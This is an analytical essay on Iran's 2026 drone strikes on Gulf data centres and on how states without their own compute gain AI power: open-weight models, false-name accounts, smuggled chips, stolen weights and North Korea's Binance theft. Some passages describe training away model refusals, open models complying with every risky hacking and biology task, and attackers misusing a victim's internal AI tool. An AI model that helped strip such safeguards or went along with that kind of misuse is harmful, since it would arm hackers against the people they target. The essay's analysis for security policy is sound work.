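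By September, some of the damage was clearly permanent. A Wall Street Journal report, *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), described damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain as still mostly offline. The next day, 15 September, Amazon said that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data hosted exclusively in" its Bahrain region. It said the same of one of its three zones in the UAE. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) adds that most customers had already moved elsewhere, some using backups. Amazon is replacing equipment in the UAE and has promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

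Amazon had prepared for failures, but not for this kind. Each of its regions has at least three zones, all within 100 kilometres of one another, so that if one fails the others can take over. This works well against accidents. If each zone had a one-in-a-hundred chance of a serious fire in a given year, and the fires were independent, the chance of all three burning in the same year would be one in a million. An enemy can choose to hit several zones at once. Amazon said the damage "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", as Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported. (An AZ, or availability zone, is a group of one or more data centres.)

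Copies in another country would have saved the data, but Gulf laws require certain public-sector data to stay within national borders. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* says that governments found they could not legally follow Amazon's advice to move it.

Amazon could easily bear the loss. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company planned to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. But the attacks were also cheap for Iran, which impaired two of the three sites in Amazon's UAE region with a handful of drones. In Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era*, Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asks who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. Iranian attack drones usually cost more than that, and one drone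 would be unlikely to destroy so large a site.

### Punishment during the war

The March attacks were punishment for a war that had already started, so they could not have deterred the United States from starting it. At most, they could have persuaded the United States to stop fighting.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards said that American technology companies were helping the United States find and kill Iranian leaders. After the July attack, Iran said it had hit the Bahrain site because Amazon provides cloud services to American military intelligence. Amazon does share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies. But in Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026), Dennis Murphy, who studies technology and international security at Georgia Tech, doubts that the American military used the sites Iran hit. He thinks Iran may have been punishing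 the UAE for its ties to Washington.

Responsible Statecraft argues that Iran saw the Gulf sites as military targets because American forces used Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, to identify targets. That doesn't show that any of this work ran in the Gulf, and outsiders can rarely tell whether it did. Andrew Reddie, who helped design the Tantalus wargame, told Goldman that a data centre can store military data and serve commercial customers at the same time.

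Iran's attacks on the data centres did not visibly slow the American bombing. American forces had struck more than 10,000 targets in Iran by the end of March, and they kept striking until the truce in April. The Pentagon could presumably run its software in other data centres, while people in the Gulf could not pay for taxis or open their banking apps. Gulf governments had lobbied against the war, according to Responsible Statecraft, and Washington did not consult them before starting it. Hurting them put pressure on the United States only as far as American leaders cared about their losses.

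Retaliation in kind did not stop Iran either, because it has no frontier data centres to lose. It does have ordinary ones, and losing one interrupted its soldiers' pay, but Iran threatened 29 more sites the same day.

Emily Harding of CSIS argues that the United States should announce that it will treat an attack on the property of critical American companies as an attack on the country, and should answer the first one with decisive force. She would leave unclear which companies the promise covers. Such a policy might deter a state that is at peace and has a lot to lose. It would probably have added little against Iran in March 2026, because the United States was already bombing the country and an Israeli air strike had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day of the war.

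### The threat against Stargate

Zolfaghari's threat in April was closer to ordinary deterrence. He told the United States what not to do and implied that Iran would leave Stargate alone if the power plants were safe.

The truce five days later is poor evidence that the threat worked, because it stopped the fighting in general and both countries had many other reasons to want it. It is also unclear whether the power plants were spared before the truce. Iran's deputy energy minister later said that attacks between 28 February and 8 April had badly damaged more than 7,000 megawatts of generating capacity, about 7 per cent of the national total, according to Anadolu's *İran'da, ABD-İsrail saldırılarında elektrik santrallerinin*. He did not say when or where, so some of the damage may have happened before Iran made its threat. In August the energy minister gave a lower figure of 4,200 megawatts,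 reported in Vesti.az's *Война лишила Иран 4200 МВт электрогенерирующих мощностей*, perhaps because engineers had repaired some plants by then.

When the fighting resumed in July, the United States carried out at least part of Trump's renewed threat to hit power plants and bridges. On 17 July Iran acknowledged "attacks on power infrastructure" in the American air campaign for the first time, according to The New Indian Express' *Iran acknowledges 'attacks on power infrastructure', urges people to use less electricity* (2026). Channels Television's *Trump Vows Tit-For-Tat Strikes On Iran Power Plants* (2026) reported that Trump promised more on 22 July. On 23 July a missile hit a power station near the Bushehr nuclear plant and cut power to a village for about two hours, according to Chouiref's *US strikes hit southern Iran, power station near Bushehr nuclear plant* (2026). On 1 September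 the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad relayed Iranian reports that American strikes on the grid had caused outages in the southern province of Hormozgan.

The United States does not seem to have tried to black out all of Iran. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in August that there had been very few outages, although American and Israeli attacks had hit power plants and disrupted nearly 230 million cubic metres of daily gas production (Demir, 2026, *US, Israeli attacks disrupted nearly 230M cubic meters of daily gas output*). Iran's threat may have helped limit the attacks on its grid. But Washington had other reasons for restraint, such as the danger that Iran would attack power and water plants in the Gulf states. Nobody outside the American government can say how much Stargate mattered.

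Iran does not appear to have carried out its threat either. News reports list attacks on Amazon's sites but none on Stargate. In September, people close to the project expected work on the first phase to continue. As late as 22 November, Mehr described Stargate as a potential target if fighting resumed.

The July attack in Bahrain makes this more puzzling. According to Exame's *Irã diz ter destruído o principal centro de dados da Amazon* (2026), the Guards said it was their response to an American strike the day before on Darkhovin, where Iran is building a nuclear power plant. Bombing an unfinished power plant was arguably the kind of act Zolfaghari had warned against. Yet Iran hit a cloud region that was already offline and left the $30 billion cluster alone.

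Iran may have feared a harsher American response, doubted that its missiles would get through, or wanted to keep the option of threatening Stargate later. It may also have been reluctant to push the UAE further into the war. These explanations all fit the public evidence, so Iran's restraint does not prove that the United States deterred it.

The threat was also weak because the UAE and its partners would have borne much of the loss. If American leaders saw a one-in-three chance that Iran would destroy the whole $30 billion cluster, and counted a fifth of that loss as their own, their expected cost would be $2 billion. That is a small sum for a government fighting a major war, and it is probably too high, because the cluster was still unfinished in April.

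### Pressure on hosts and investors

Iran has since aimed more of its threats at the Gulf states themselves. In October the speaker of its parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority". He warned governments, funds and firms in the region not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help with attacks on Iran, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Threatening Gulf governments makes more sense than trying to punish Washington by hurting Gulf residents, because those governments can decide whether to host the data centres.

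EnterpriseAM reports that work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, though insurance costs have risen sharply. An insurance broker told Goldman that some insurers would not accept certain risks. Responsible Statecraft reports that the British developer Pure DC paused decisions about expanding in Abu Dhabi, while the investment firm Brookfield confirmed a $20 billion partnership in Qatar. Two Egyptian companies hope to win business from the Gulf and have committed $400 million in initial capital.

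OpenAI's position is less clear. It had agreed to be the first tenant of the Abu Dhabi campus and eventually take a fifth of the capacity. The Wall Street Journal reported that the deal appeared to be stalled, citing people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had not signed a lease by mid-September. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" in the UAE. The war is an obvious reason to hesitate, but price, financing or the supply of chips could also delay a lease of that size.

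The strikes have had a clearer effect on the design of the campus. Six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Most of the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground, and officials are considering putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* presents this as a victory for Iran, a claim that goes well beyond the Reuters report it cites.

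If the UAE spreads out its data centres, the project will probably cost more, partly because of Iran's strikes, but another Iranian attack would achieve less. Iran attacked data centres in the UAE even though the country was not trying to build superintelligence, so the UAE has little reason to follow the MAIM proposal against hardening AI projects.

Responsible Statecraft also notes that Iran did not attack Chinese data centres in the Gulf. A Gulf government might conclude that Chinese equipment is safer to host, but it could lose its supply of American chips if it bought that equipment. So far the UAE seems to prefer American chips and stronger walls.

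At the end of November, Iran made its broadest threat yet. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, told CNN that Iran could attack American-linked data centres in the region if Trump ordered new strikes, and that this would start the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He did not name any sites, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*. He was surely exaggerating, because losing every data centre in the Middle East would remove about 3 per cent of the world's capacity, and many of the sites he threatened are still under construction. Investors in those projects might still take him seriously.

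### What the case says about frontier AI

None of the known attacks hit a cluster that trains frontier models. Most of those clusters are in the United States, which Iran's missiles can't reach. Amazon's sites were within reach, just across the Gulf, and attacking them was less dangerous than attacking American soil. North Korea's missiles could reach data centres in Virginia or Texas, but firing them would invite a war with the nuclear-armed United States that North Korea could not survive. A state without frontier compute can therefore gain leverage by threatening data centres mainly when companies build valuable ones in a more exposed country nearby.

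Iran also had a different aim from a state following MAIM, which would use a kinetic attack to stop a bid for superintelligence. Iran was trying to make a war more expensive for its enemies. It wrecked Amazon's buildings, which supports the claim that data centres are hard to protect but doesn't show whether the threat of an attack would make a government give up a superintelligence project.

Stargate UAE could change this, because once it opens, Iranian drones will be able to reach enough computing power to train a frontier model. Its owners could reduce the danger by using it mainly to run finished models, so that an attack would interrupt services in the Gulf but not delay research in America. Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, has described Stargate UAE as a way to connect the country's government agencies and businesses to the most advanced models.

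### The Strait of Hormuz

Iran has more leverage through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage out of the Gulf, than through strikes on data centres. About a fifth of the world's oil and gas normally passes through the strait, according to The Indian Express' *Ceasefire collapse*. Closing it raises prices for importers everywhere, whereas the loss of Amazon's Bahrain region mostly hurt its customers there.

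The strait is also a better bargaining tool because Iran can reopen it, whereas it can't restore a data centre it has destroyed and can only promise not to attack others. In July Iran said about half of prewar traffic had resumed, along routes it had chosen. It has since set seven conditions for reopening the strait, including an end to the war, to sanctions and to the American naval blockade.

Even this leverage has not brought Iran a settlement. On 7 July the United States struck more than 80 targets in what it called a direct response to Iranian attacks on ships, and Trump then declared the ceasefire over. In August Pezeshkian admitted that lower oil exports were leaving Iran short of foreign currency. By the end of November the dispute over the strait was still unresolved, and Iran had a severe currency crisis and record inflation.

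The closure has also delayed some data centre construction in the Gulf, according to EnterpriseAM, which cites the firm BCS Consultancy. The region's internet cables are at risk too. Seventeen cables through the Red Sea carry most of the data traffic between Europe, Asia and Africa, and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, have threatened that route as well. In Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026), the internet analyst Doug Madory warns that closing both routes at once would cause disruption around the world.

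A long closure of the strait could also affect chip supplies, so in principle Iran could slow AI development without hitting any data centres. Before the war, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool silicon wafers, and shipped it through the strait. Qatar also supplied at least a quarter of Taiwan's imported liquefied natural gas, and Taiwan's chip factories depend on a grid that gets more than two-fifths of its electricity from gas. Chip makers can buy helium elsewhere and outbid most other users, so higher prices seem more likely than a halt in production.

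Iran would struggle to put that pressure on the United States alone, because China buys much of its oil and gas from the Gulf and also uses many Taiwanese chips. A closure long enough to hurt American AI developers would also hurt China, one of the few large countries still willing to trade with Iran.

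## How much AI power can a state get without its own data centres?

Iran threatened data centres and closed a strait without needing any AI of its own. A state without frontier compute can also get AI from others, and might use it to steal money or threaten damage it couldn't otherwise do. For this it needs a trained model and some chips to run it on.

A state without its own data centres almost certainly cannot train a frontier model. With 1,000 H100s, the illustrative model described earlier would take more than nine years to train. Running the finished model is much easier, since it fits in the memory of thirteen H100s. Adapting a finished model, for instance by training away its refusals, takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it.

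### Models anyone can download

An open-weight model is free to download and its developer can't take it back, but it is a few months behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on a combined index. On 3 December the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores sooner with private models, so open models are probably further behind the frontier than these figures show.

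Open-weight models lag further behind in hacking. In October 2026 Barry's Epoch AI study, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranked GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model, when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In the newsletter *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind overall and probably did better on tests than in practice, and pointed out that a month now brings more progress than it used to.

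A six-month delay protects people only if they use the time to fix their software. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so a state could use an older model against anyone who is slow to update.

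Open models also have weak safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

It is hard to know how much Iran or North Korea relies on open models, because a downloaded model can run on a computer with no internet connection. North Korea has strong reason to use them, and it reportedly has enough older chips to run small ones.

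### Why chips still limit the number of copies

The best open models need a lot of hardware. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, an article in Tom's Hardware, reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes and need at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, listed 64 or more chips in its setup for serving the model. The best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top of Mozilla's chart, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 points below. A state with only a few chips is therefore much more than three months behind.

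The number of chips also limits how many tasks a state can run at once. One H100 can produce at most about 200 tokens a second from the illustrative model, based on the earlier rule of two operations per weight for each token. An AI agent, a copy of the model working on a task by itself, might use 50 tokens a second, so each chip could support at most about four agents.

| H100s | Agents at once | What that many chips would mean |
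|---|---|---|
| 100 | 400 | A facility that fits in a shipping container |
| 10,000 | 40,000 | A site large enough for satellites to spot its cooling equipment |
| 4.6 million | 18 million | Everything China can draw on in 2026 |

These figures are rough, because memory limits slow real chips down, while many newer models need less computation because they use only some of their weights for each token. Still, 1,000 chips might support several thousand AI hackers, about as many as the human hackers South Korea estimates the North employs. That would be a large gain for North Korea, but its enemies could run millions of better agents to defend themselves.

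The same chips will do more each year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If the whole fall came from better software, a state that can run 400 agents today could run 5,200 equally capable ones on the same chips next year. Some of the fall comes from newer chips, however, so a state that can't buy them would gain less.

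Richer countries benefit from falling costs too, so a state without frontier compute would not catch up with them. But some dangers arise once a model reaches a fixed level of ability. Once a cheap model can break into a poorly defended hospital network, a much better model elsewhere helps the hospital only if someone uses it to improve the defences.

### Commercial services under false names

A subscription to a commercial service gives a state access to a frontier model and the chips to run it, without the wait for an open model to catch up. The leading American companies do not serve Iran or North Korea, so users there have to hide who they are. The companies can also read their requests, close their accounts and give the evidence to investigators.

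Threat reports from Google and Anthropic, which cover only the users the companies caught, show that both Iran and North Korea have used American AI models. In January 2025 Google reported that more than ten Iranian state-backed groups had used its Gemini model, and that Iranians were the heaviest users among the state hackers it tracked. Gemini helped the hackers work faster but did not appear to give them new kinds of attack. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Koreans had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at large American companies, although some could not write basic code or professional English without it. In February 2026 Google described a North Korean group using Gemini to research potential targets at defence and security firms.

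AI also helps North Koreans hide who and where they are. According to Fortune (2025), North Koreans working at cryptocurrency companies used it to pretend they were in other countries. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, receives fake job applications daily that it suspects come from North Korea. Its security chief, quoted in ITC.ua's *North Korean hackers are trying to get a job at Binance*, said that some applicants alter their voices and faces during video interviews.

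Companies can respond by checking identities, watching for suspicious requests and keeping their most dangerous models from the public. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) doubts that withholding models still achieves much. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster and more sophisticated. Uren reads the warning as an admission that governments can no longer restrict powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users.

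Some closed models' abilities also reach the public through distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. thezvi thinks Moonshot did this with Claude. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reported that Michiel Bakker of MIT and Google DeepMind thinks distillation alone can't explain how good Moonshot's Kimi K3 is. But if Moonshot did use Claude's answers, North Korea can now get some of Claude's abilities by downloading Kimi K3, without a Claude account.

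### Rented and smuggled chips

A state can rent chips abroad instead of smuggling them. If an H100 costs $2.50 an hour, 1,000 of them cost about $22 million a year. At that price, the five-week training run on 100,000 chips would cost about $210 million. North Korea could afford that, but a cloud company would surely ask who wanted so many chips. A front company would have a better chance of renting a few hundred.

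Chinese companies rent large numbers of chips abroad. Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis says this makes part of the American export controls pointless. Iran and North Korea face much broader sanctions, so a provider would take a greater legal risk by serving them. Governments could make renting chips abroad harder by requiring cloud companies to verify who their customers are and who is really paying.

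Smuggling gives a state chips that no provider can switch off, and the trade into China shows that it can work on a large scale. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $35,000 each, that would be about 4,600 chips, less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate.

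The best-known cases of chip smuggling involve China, which has a huge industry ready to use the chips. North Korea would need far fewer, and its smugglers have long evaded sanctions. But to run the chips, it would also need reliable electricity, spare parts and skilled engineers, all of which are scarce there.

### Stolen weights and help from a patron

Stealing a closed model's weights would remove the delay. The state would get a frontier model that nobody could monitor, though it would still need chips to run it. The reports by Google and Anthropic describe Iranian and North Korean users asking models for help, not stealing their weights. North Korea's hackers are skilled enough that they could steal weights in the future.

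Model weights are large files, which makes them harder to steal over a network. Copying one terabyte at 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. A company that limits how much data can leave its systems could stretch this to months and would have a better chance of noticing the theft. An employee with a portable drive could avoid those limits.

A patron could supply North Korea with chips, cloud access or a private model. Russia has little AI to offer. China has much more, but it is short of chips itself, so it is unlikely to give North Korea many. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks Chinese companies publish their models' weights partly because this shortage keeps them from running enough copies for their customers. North Korea can use the published models for free.

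### North Korea's thefts

Hacking already earns North Korea a great deal of money, mostly in cryptocurrency, which thieves can move without a bank. Exchanges hold so much of it for their customers that one break-in can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to ITC.ua, North Koreans stole $1.3 billion in 47 incidents in 2024. The FBI (2024) and other agencies attributed one of these thefts, of $308 million from the Japanese exchange DMM, to TraderTraitor, the FBI's name for North Korean hacking of cryptocurrency companies.

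In February 2025 the same operation stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025). Fortune (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike put North Korea's total for that year at $2.02 billion, up 51 per cent. On 29 October 2026 hackers took about $6.3 billion from Binance, more than three times that total.

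Binance traces the theft to June, when an engineer installed a tampered version of a software tool to get an AI coding assistant. IBTimes UK's *Binance Hackers Used Fake Job Interview and Malicious Ad* (2026) adds that an online advertisement had placed the tampered version above the genuine one in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's passwords, but the hackers had already learned who looked after the company's wallets.

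Binance then detected 57 other threats that it thought came from North Korea, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*. In September a fake recruiter approached a second engineer. After two interviews for a job at an invented company, he downloaded an "assignment" containing malware onto his work computer. On 20 October the hackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' machines.

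The hackers waited nine days, then sent commands to the internal service that signs Binance's transactions, so they did not need to steal the wallet keys. They moved 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and the last unauthorised transfer came almost four hours after the first.

Binance and others froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Tribune's *Binance reveals fake recruitment interviews, compromised AI tool*. That left the thieves with about $3.5 billion, by most estimates more than a tenth of North Korea's annual economic output, though laundering will use up some of it. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) notes that such thefts are believed to help pay for nuclear weapons and missiles.

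If the full $3.5 billion were available, North Korea could buy about 100,000 H100s at $35,000 each, enough to train a frontier model in about five weeks. It would still have to find a seller and hide a site that uses about 100 megawatts.

The thefts also weaken other countries' threats. Sanctions are among the main threats the United States can make against a government with no frontier AI to lose, and a government that can steal billions has less reason to fear them. Theft is not a complete way around sanctions, however, since Binance's partners froze nearly half of the money.

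### How much AI mattered at Binance

The day after the theft, analysts quoted in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) said they saw no sign of AI. On 3 November, Binance disclosed in a report that its internal AI tool had played a role, and its co-chief executive Richard Teng said the attackers had used "AI techniques". But the company did not say what the tool was or how the hackers had used it, as HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* points out.

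Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the hackers' use of the victim's own AI was the only new element. The infected software, fake recruiter and stolen passwords did not require a language model, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. This interpretation seems to fit the public evidence best. The hackers behind the Bybit theft also started with a developer's laptop, and they took $1.5 billion without any reported help from a victim's AI.

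AI may have helped in ways that left no trace, such as writing the malware or the recruiter's messages. But the theft is weak evidence that better models have given North Korea a new kind of power. It is stronger evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they let AI tools control employees' computers. An AI company that uses such tools for research has the same weakness, and its model weights would be a tempting target.

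### Attacks on infrastructure

To threaten a country into changing its behaviour, rather than steal money from it, a state would have to be able to do serious harm, for example by shutting down power stations or water systems. In April 2026 the FBI and other American agencies warned that hackers affiliated with Iran were exploiting the industrial controllers that run such equipment across the United States.

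AI can help with the early stages of such an attack, including finding flaws and moving through a network. But Kimi K3 was well behind the best closed models in a simulated attack set by CAISI and AISI. Physical equipment adds difficulty because an attacker has to understand the particular plant, and operators can often restart it by hand. A state could more easily cause many short disruptions than one national disaster.

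Short disruptions could still frighten people, particularly if hospitals lost power. But they would give the victim time to retaliate and repair its systems, so they would be a poor substitute for nuclear weapons, which can do enormous harm before anyone can stop them.

### Biological weapons

A deadly engineered virus could do far more harm than a blackout. The US State Department says that North Korea has an offensive biological weapons programme, and AI could help its scientists with research. SaferAI's tests suggest that open models are only a few months behind closed ones on biology tasks.

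AI advice isn't enough to make a weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin failed before it turned to sarin. A government has better laboratories and more time than a cult, so AI would remove a smaller share of its difficulties. AI may make more difference to small groups, which lack the expertise that states already have.

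Contagious weapons are also hard to use as a threat. Nobody can control where an epidemic spreads, and North Korea, which has poor hospitals and few vaccines, feared Covid-19 enough to close its borders in January 2020. A threat to start a pandemic would be believable mainly if Kim thought his rule was about to end. Both Iran and North Korea have joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so making the threat openly would mean admitting that they had broken it.

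### Can a secret weapon deter anyone?

A weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. The Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme for about two decades while denying that it existed. The programme gave Moscow another option in a war but did little to deter one, because it was secret.

A state can deter its enemies without admitting that it has a weapon. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its enemies are sure that it does. Deterrence depends on the harm the weapon would do, multiplied by how likely the enemy thinks it is that the state has the weapon and would use it.

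Cyberweapons are difficult to use as a deterrent because demonstrating one helps the enemy defend against it. Suppose a hidden flaw in a power grid would let North Korea do 100 units of harm to an enemy that hopes to gain 10. If the enemy sees only a 5 per cent chance that North Korea can do it, the expected harm is 5, which is too little to deter it. A demonstration might raise the chance to 90 per cent. But if the enemy then repairs the flaw and most of the damage, leaving 5 units of harm, the expected harm falls to 4.5.

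AI could make software flaws easy to find. A state that could reveal one flaw and quickly find ten more could demonstrate its threat without losing it. But this would favour countries with better models, because their defenders could search the same software first. A state using a six-month-old model would have to rely on its enemies being slow to find and fix the flaws.

Deniability helps a state get away with theft, but makes it harder to extract concessions from the victim. Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026) reported that North Korea rejected the FBI's accusation that it was behind the hack. Yeni Şafak's *FBI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump also doubted the accusation, telling reporters "We don't know if it's North Korea". IBTimes UK's *Who Is TraderTraitor?* (2026) notes that the FBI had named no individuals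 and hadn't explained how the hackers got in. This doubt makes retaliation less likely and lets North Korea keep the money, but a president who isn't sure who attacked has no reason to make concessions to Kim.

An anonymous threat can work if it comes with a clear demand. In 2014 hackers whom the United States linked to North Korea broke into Sony Pictures and, under a false name, demanded that it withdraw a comedy mocking Kim Jong Un. Sony cancelled the main cinema release but soon put the film online and in some smaller cinemas. The demand also pointed to the likely culprit, since few others cared so much about the film. A demand to lift sanctions on North Korea would reveal who sent it in the same way.

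AI seems to give states without their own data centres money and more ways to cause trouble, but not much of a deterrent. It might do more for a state that already has nuclear weapons, because the money could help pay for them.

### The nonproliferation plan

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors" by three methods. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and stopping smugglers. Information security means protecting the weights of the best models. AI security means building safeguards into models that detect and refuse harmful requests. The plan makes sense for closed models, which need all three. But the weights of open models are already public, so information security does not apply to them, and AI security largely fails because users can remove the safeguards.

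Chip tracking would include reports of suspicious shipments, inspections of inventories and features in the chip that reveal its location. These would make smuggling harder than it is now, when a false label can get a chip across a border. But a small state needs only 1,000 chips, about one in 20,000 of the roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world. A system that lost track of 0.1 per cent of them would miss about 20,000, enough to run many thousands of agents. It would still stop anyone from secretly collecting 100,000, so tracking is much better at preventing training than at preventing use.

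Information security would at least keep the newest models out of reach. The Binance theft suggests that this is difficult, since the company was already watching for North Korean hackers and had stopped an earlier intrusion by the same attackers. AI companies should expect equally patient attackers, though model weights only have to stay secret until open models catch up, which now takes a few months.

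Moonshot tried to make its open model Kimi K3.1 Pro safer before release by removing hacking data from its training. The model scored 81.0 per cent on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5 per cent for a similar version without the safety measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The Next Web reported in October that the previous model had scored 33 per cent. The filtering therefore removed less than a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, probably because a model that is good at ordinary programming can work out much of the rest. Someone with the weights could also train the missing knowledge back in.

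Moonshot says it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with its open models. This is a real limit, but it rises whenever a closed model gets better at hacking, so open models could become extremely dangerous without breaking it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders by letting organisations check old software that few others look at.

In October 2026 China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of tools for finding software flaws. This supports the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that great powers share an interest in keeping such tools from others. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, so it would not cover the models North Korea can already download. Officials had not yet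 said when a final version would take effect.

The United States has not stopped open releases either. It debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The decision makes commercial sense, because if only the United States banned open releases, developers would use more Chinese models. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of them.

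### How far the uranium analogy goes

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, which governments learned to control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison works well in some ways, because both are physical objects that inspectors can count and both depend on equipment that few countries can make. Advanced chips are even harder to produce than enriched uranium, since only one company makes the best machines for printing them.

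A nuclear bomb needs a minimum amount of material. International inspectors treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one weapon, and a state with a tenth of that cannot build one. But with a tenth of the chips it wants, a state can still run a tenth as many AI agents, or take ten times as long to do the same work. Chips also become more useful every year as software improves, while uranium does not.

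Published weights have no good nuclear equivalent. They are closer to a weapon's design than to its fuel, because they are information that anyone can copy. But a bomb design is useless without rare material, while smaller AI models run on chips already in ordinary computers all over the world. A government also can't seize a published model the way it can seize a shipment of uranium, because once thousands of people have downloaded the model, nobody can find and delete every copy.

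Chip controls are therefore worth keeping because they can stop a state from training its own frontier models or running very large numbers of copies. Governments would do better to prevent smaller attacks by controlling what an attacker needs besides the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. Cryptocurrency firms can freeze stolen money quickly, as they did after the Binance theft. Software companies can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws in the months before open models can exploit them, though AISI warns that they have less and less time to do so, according to The Decoder.
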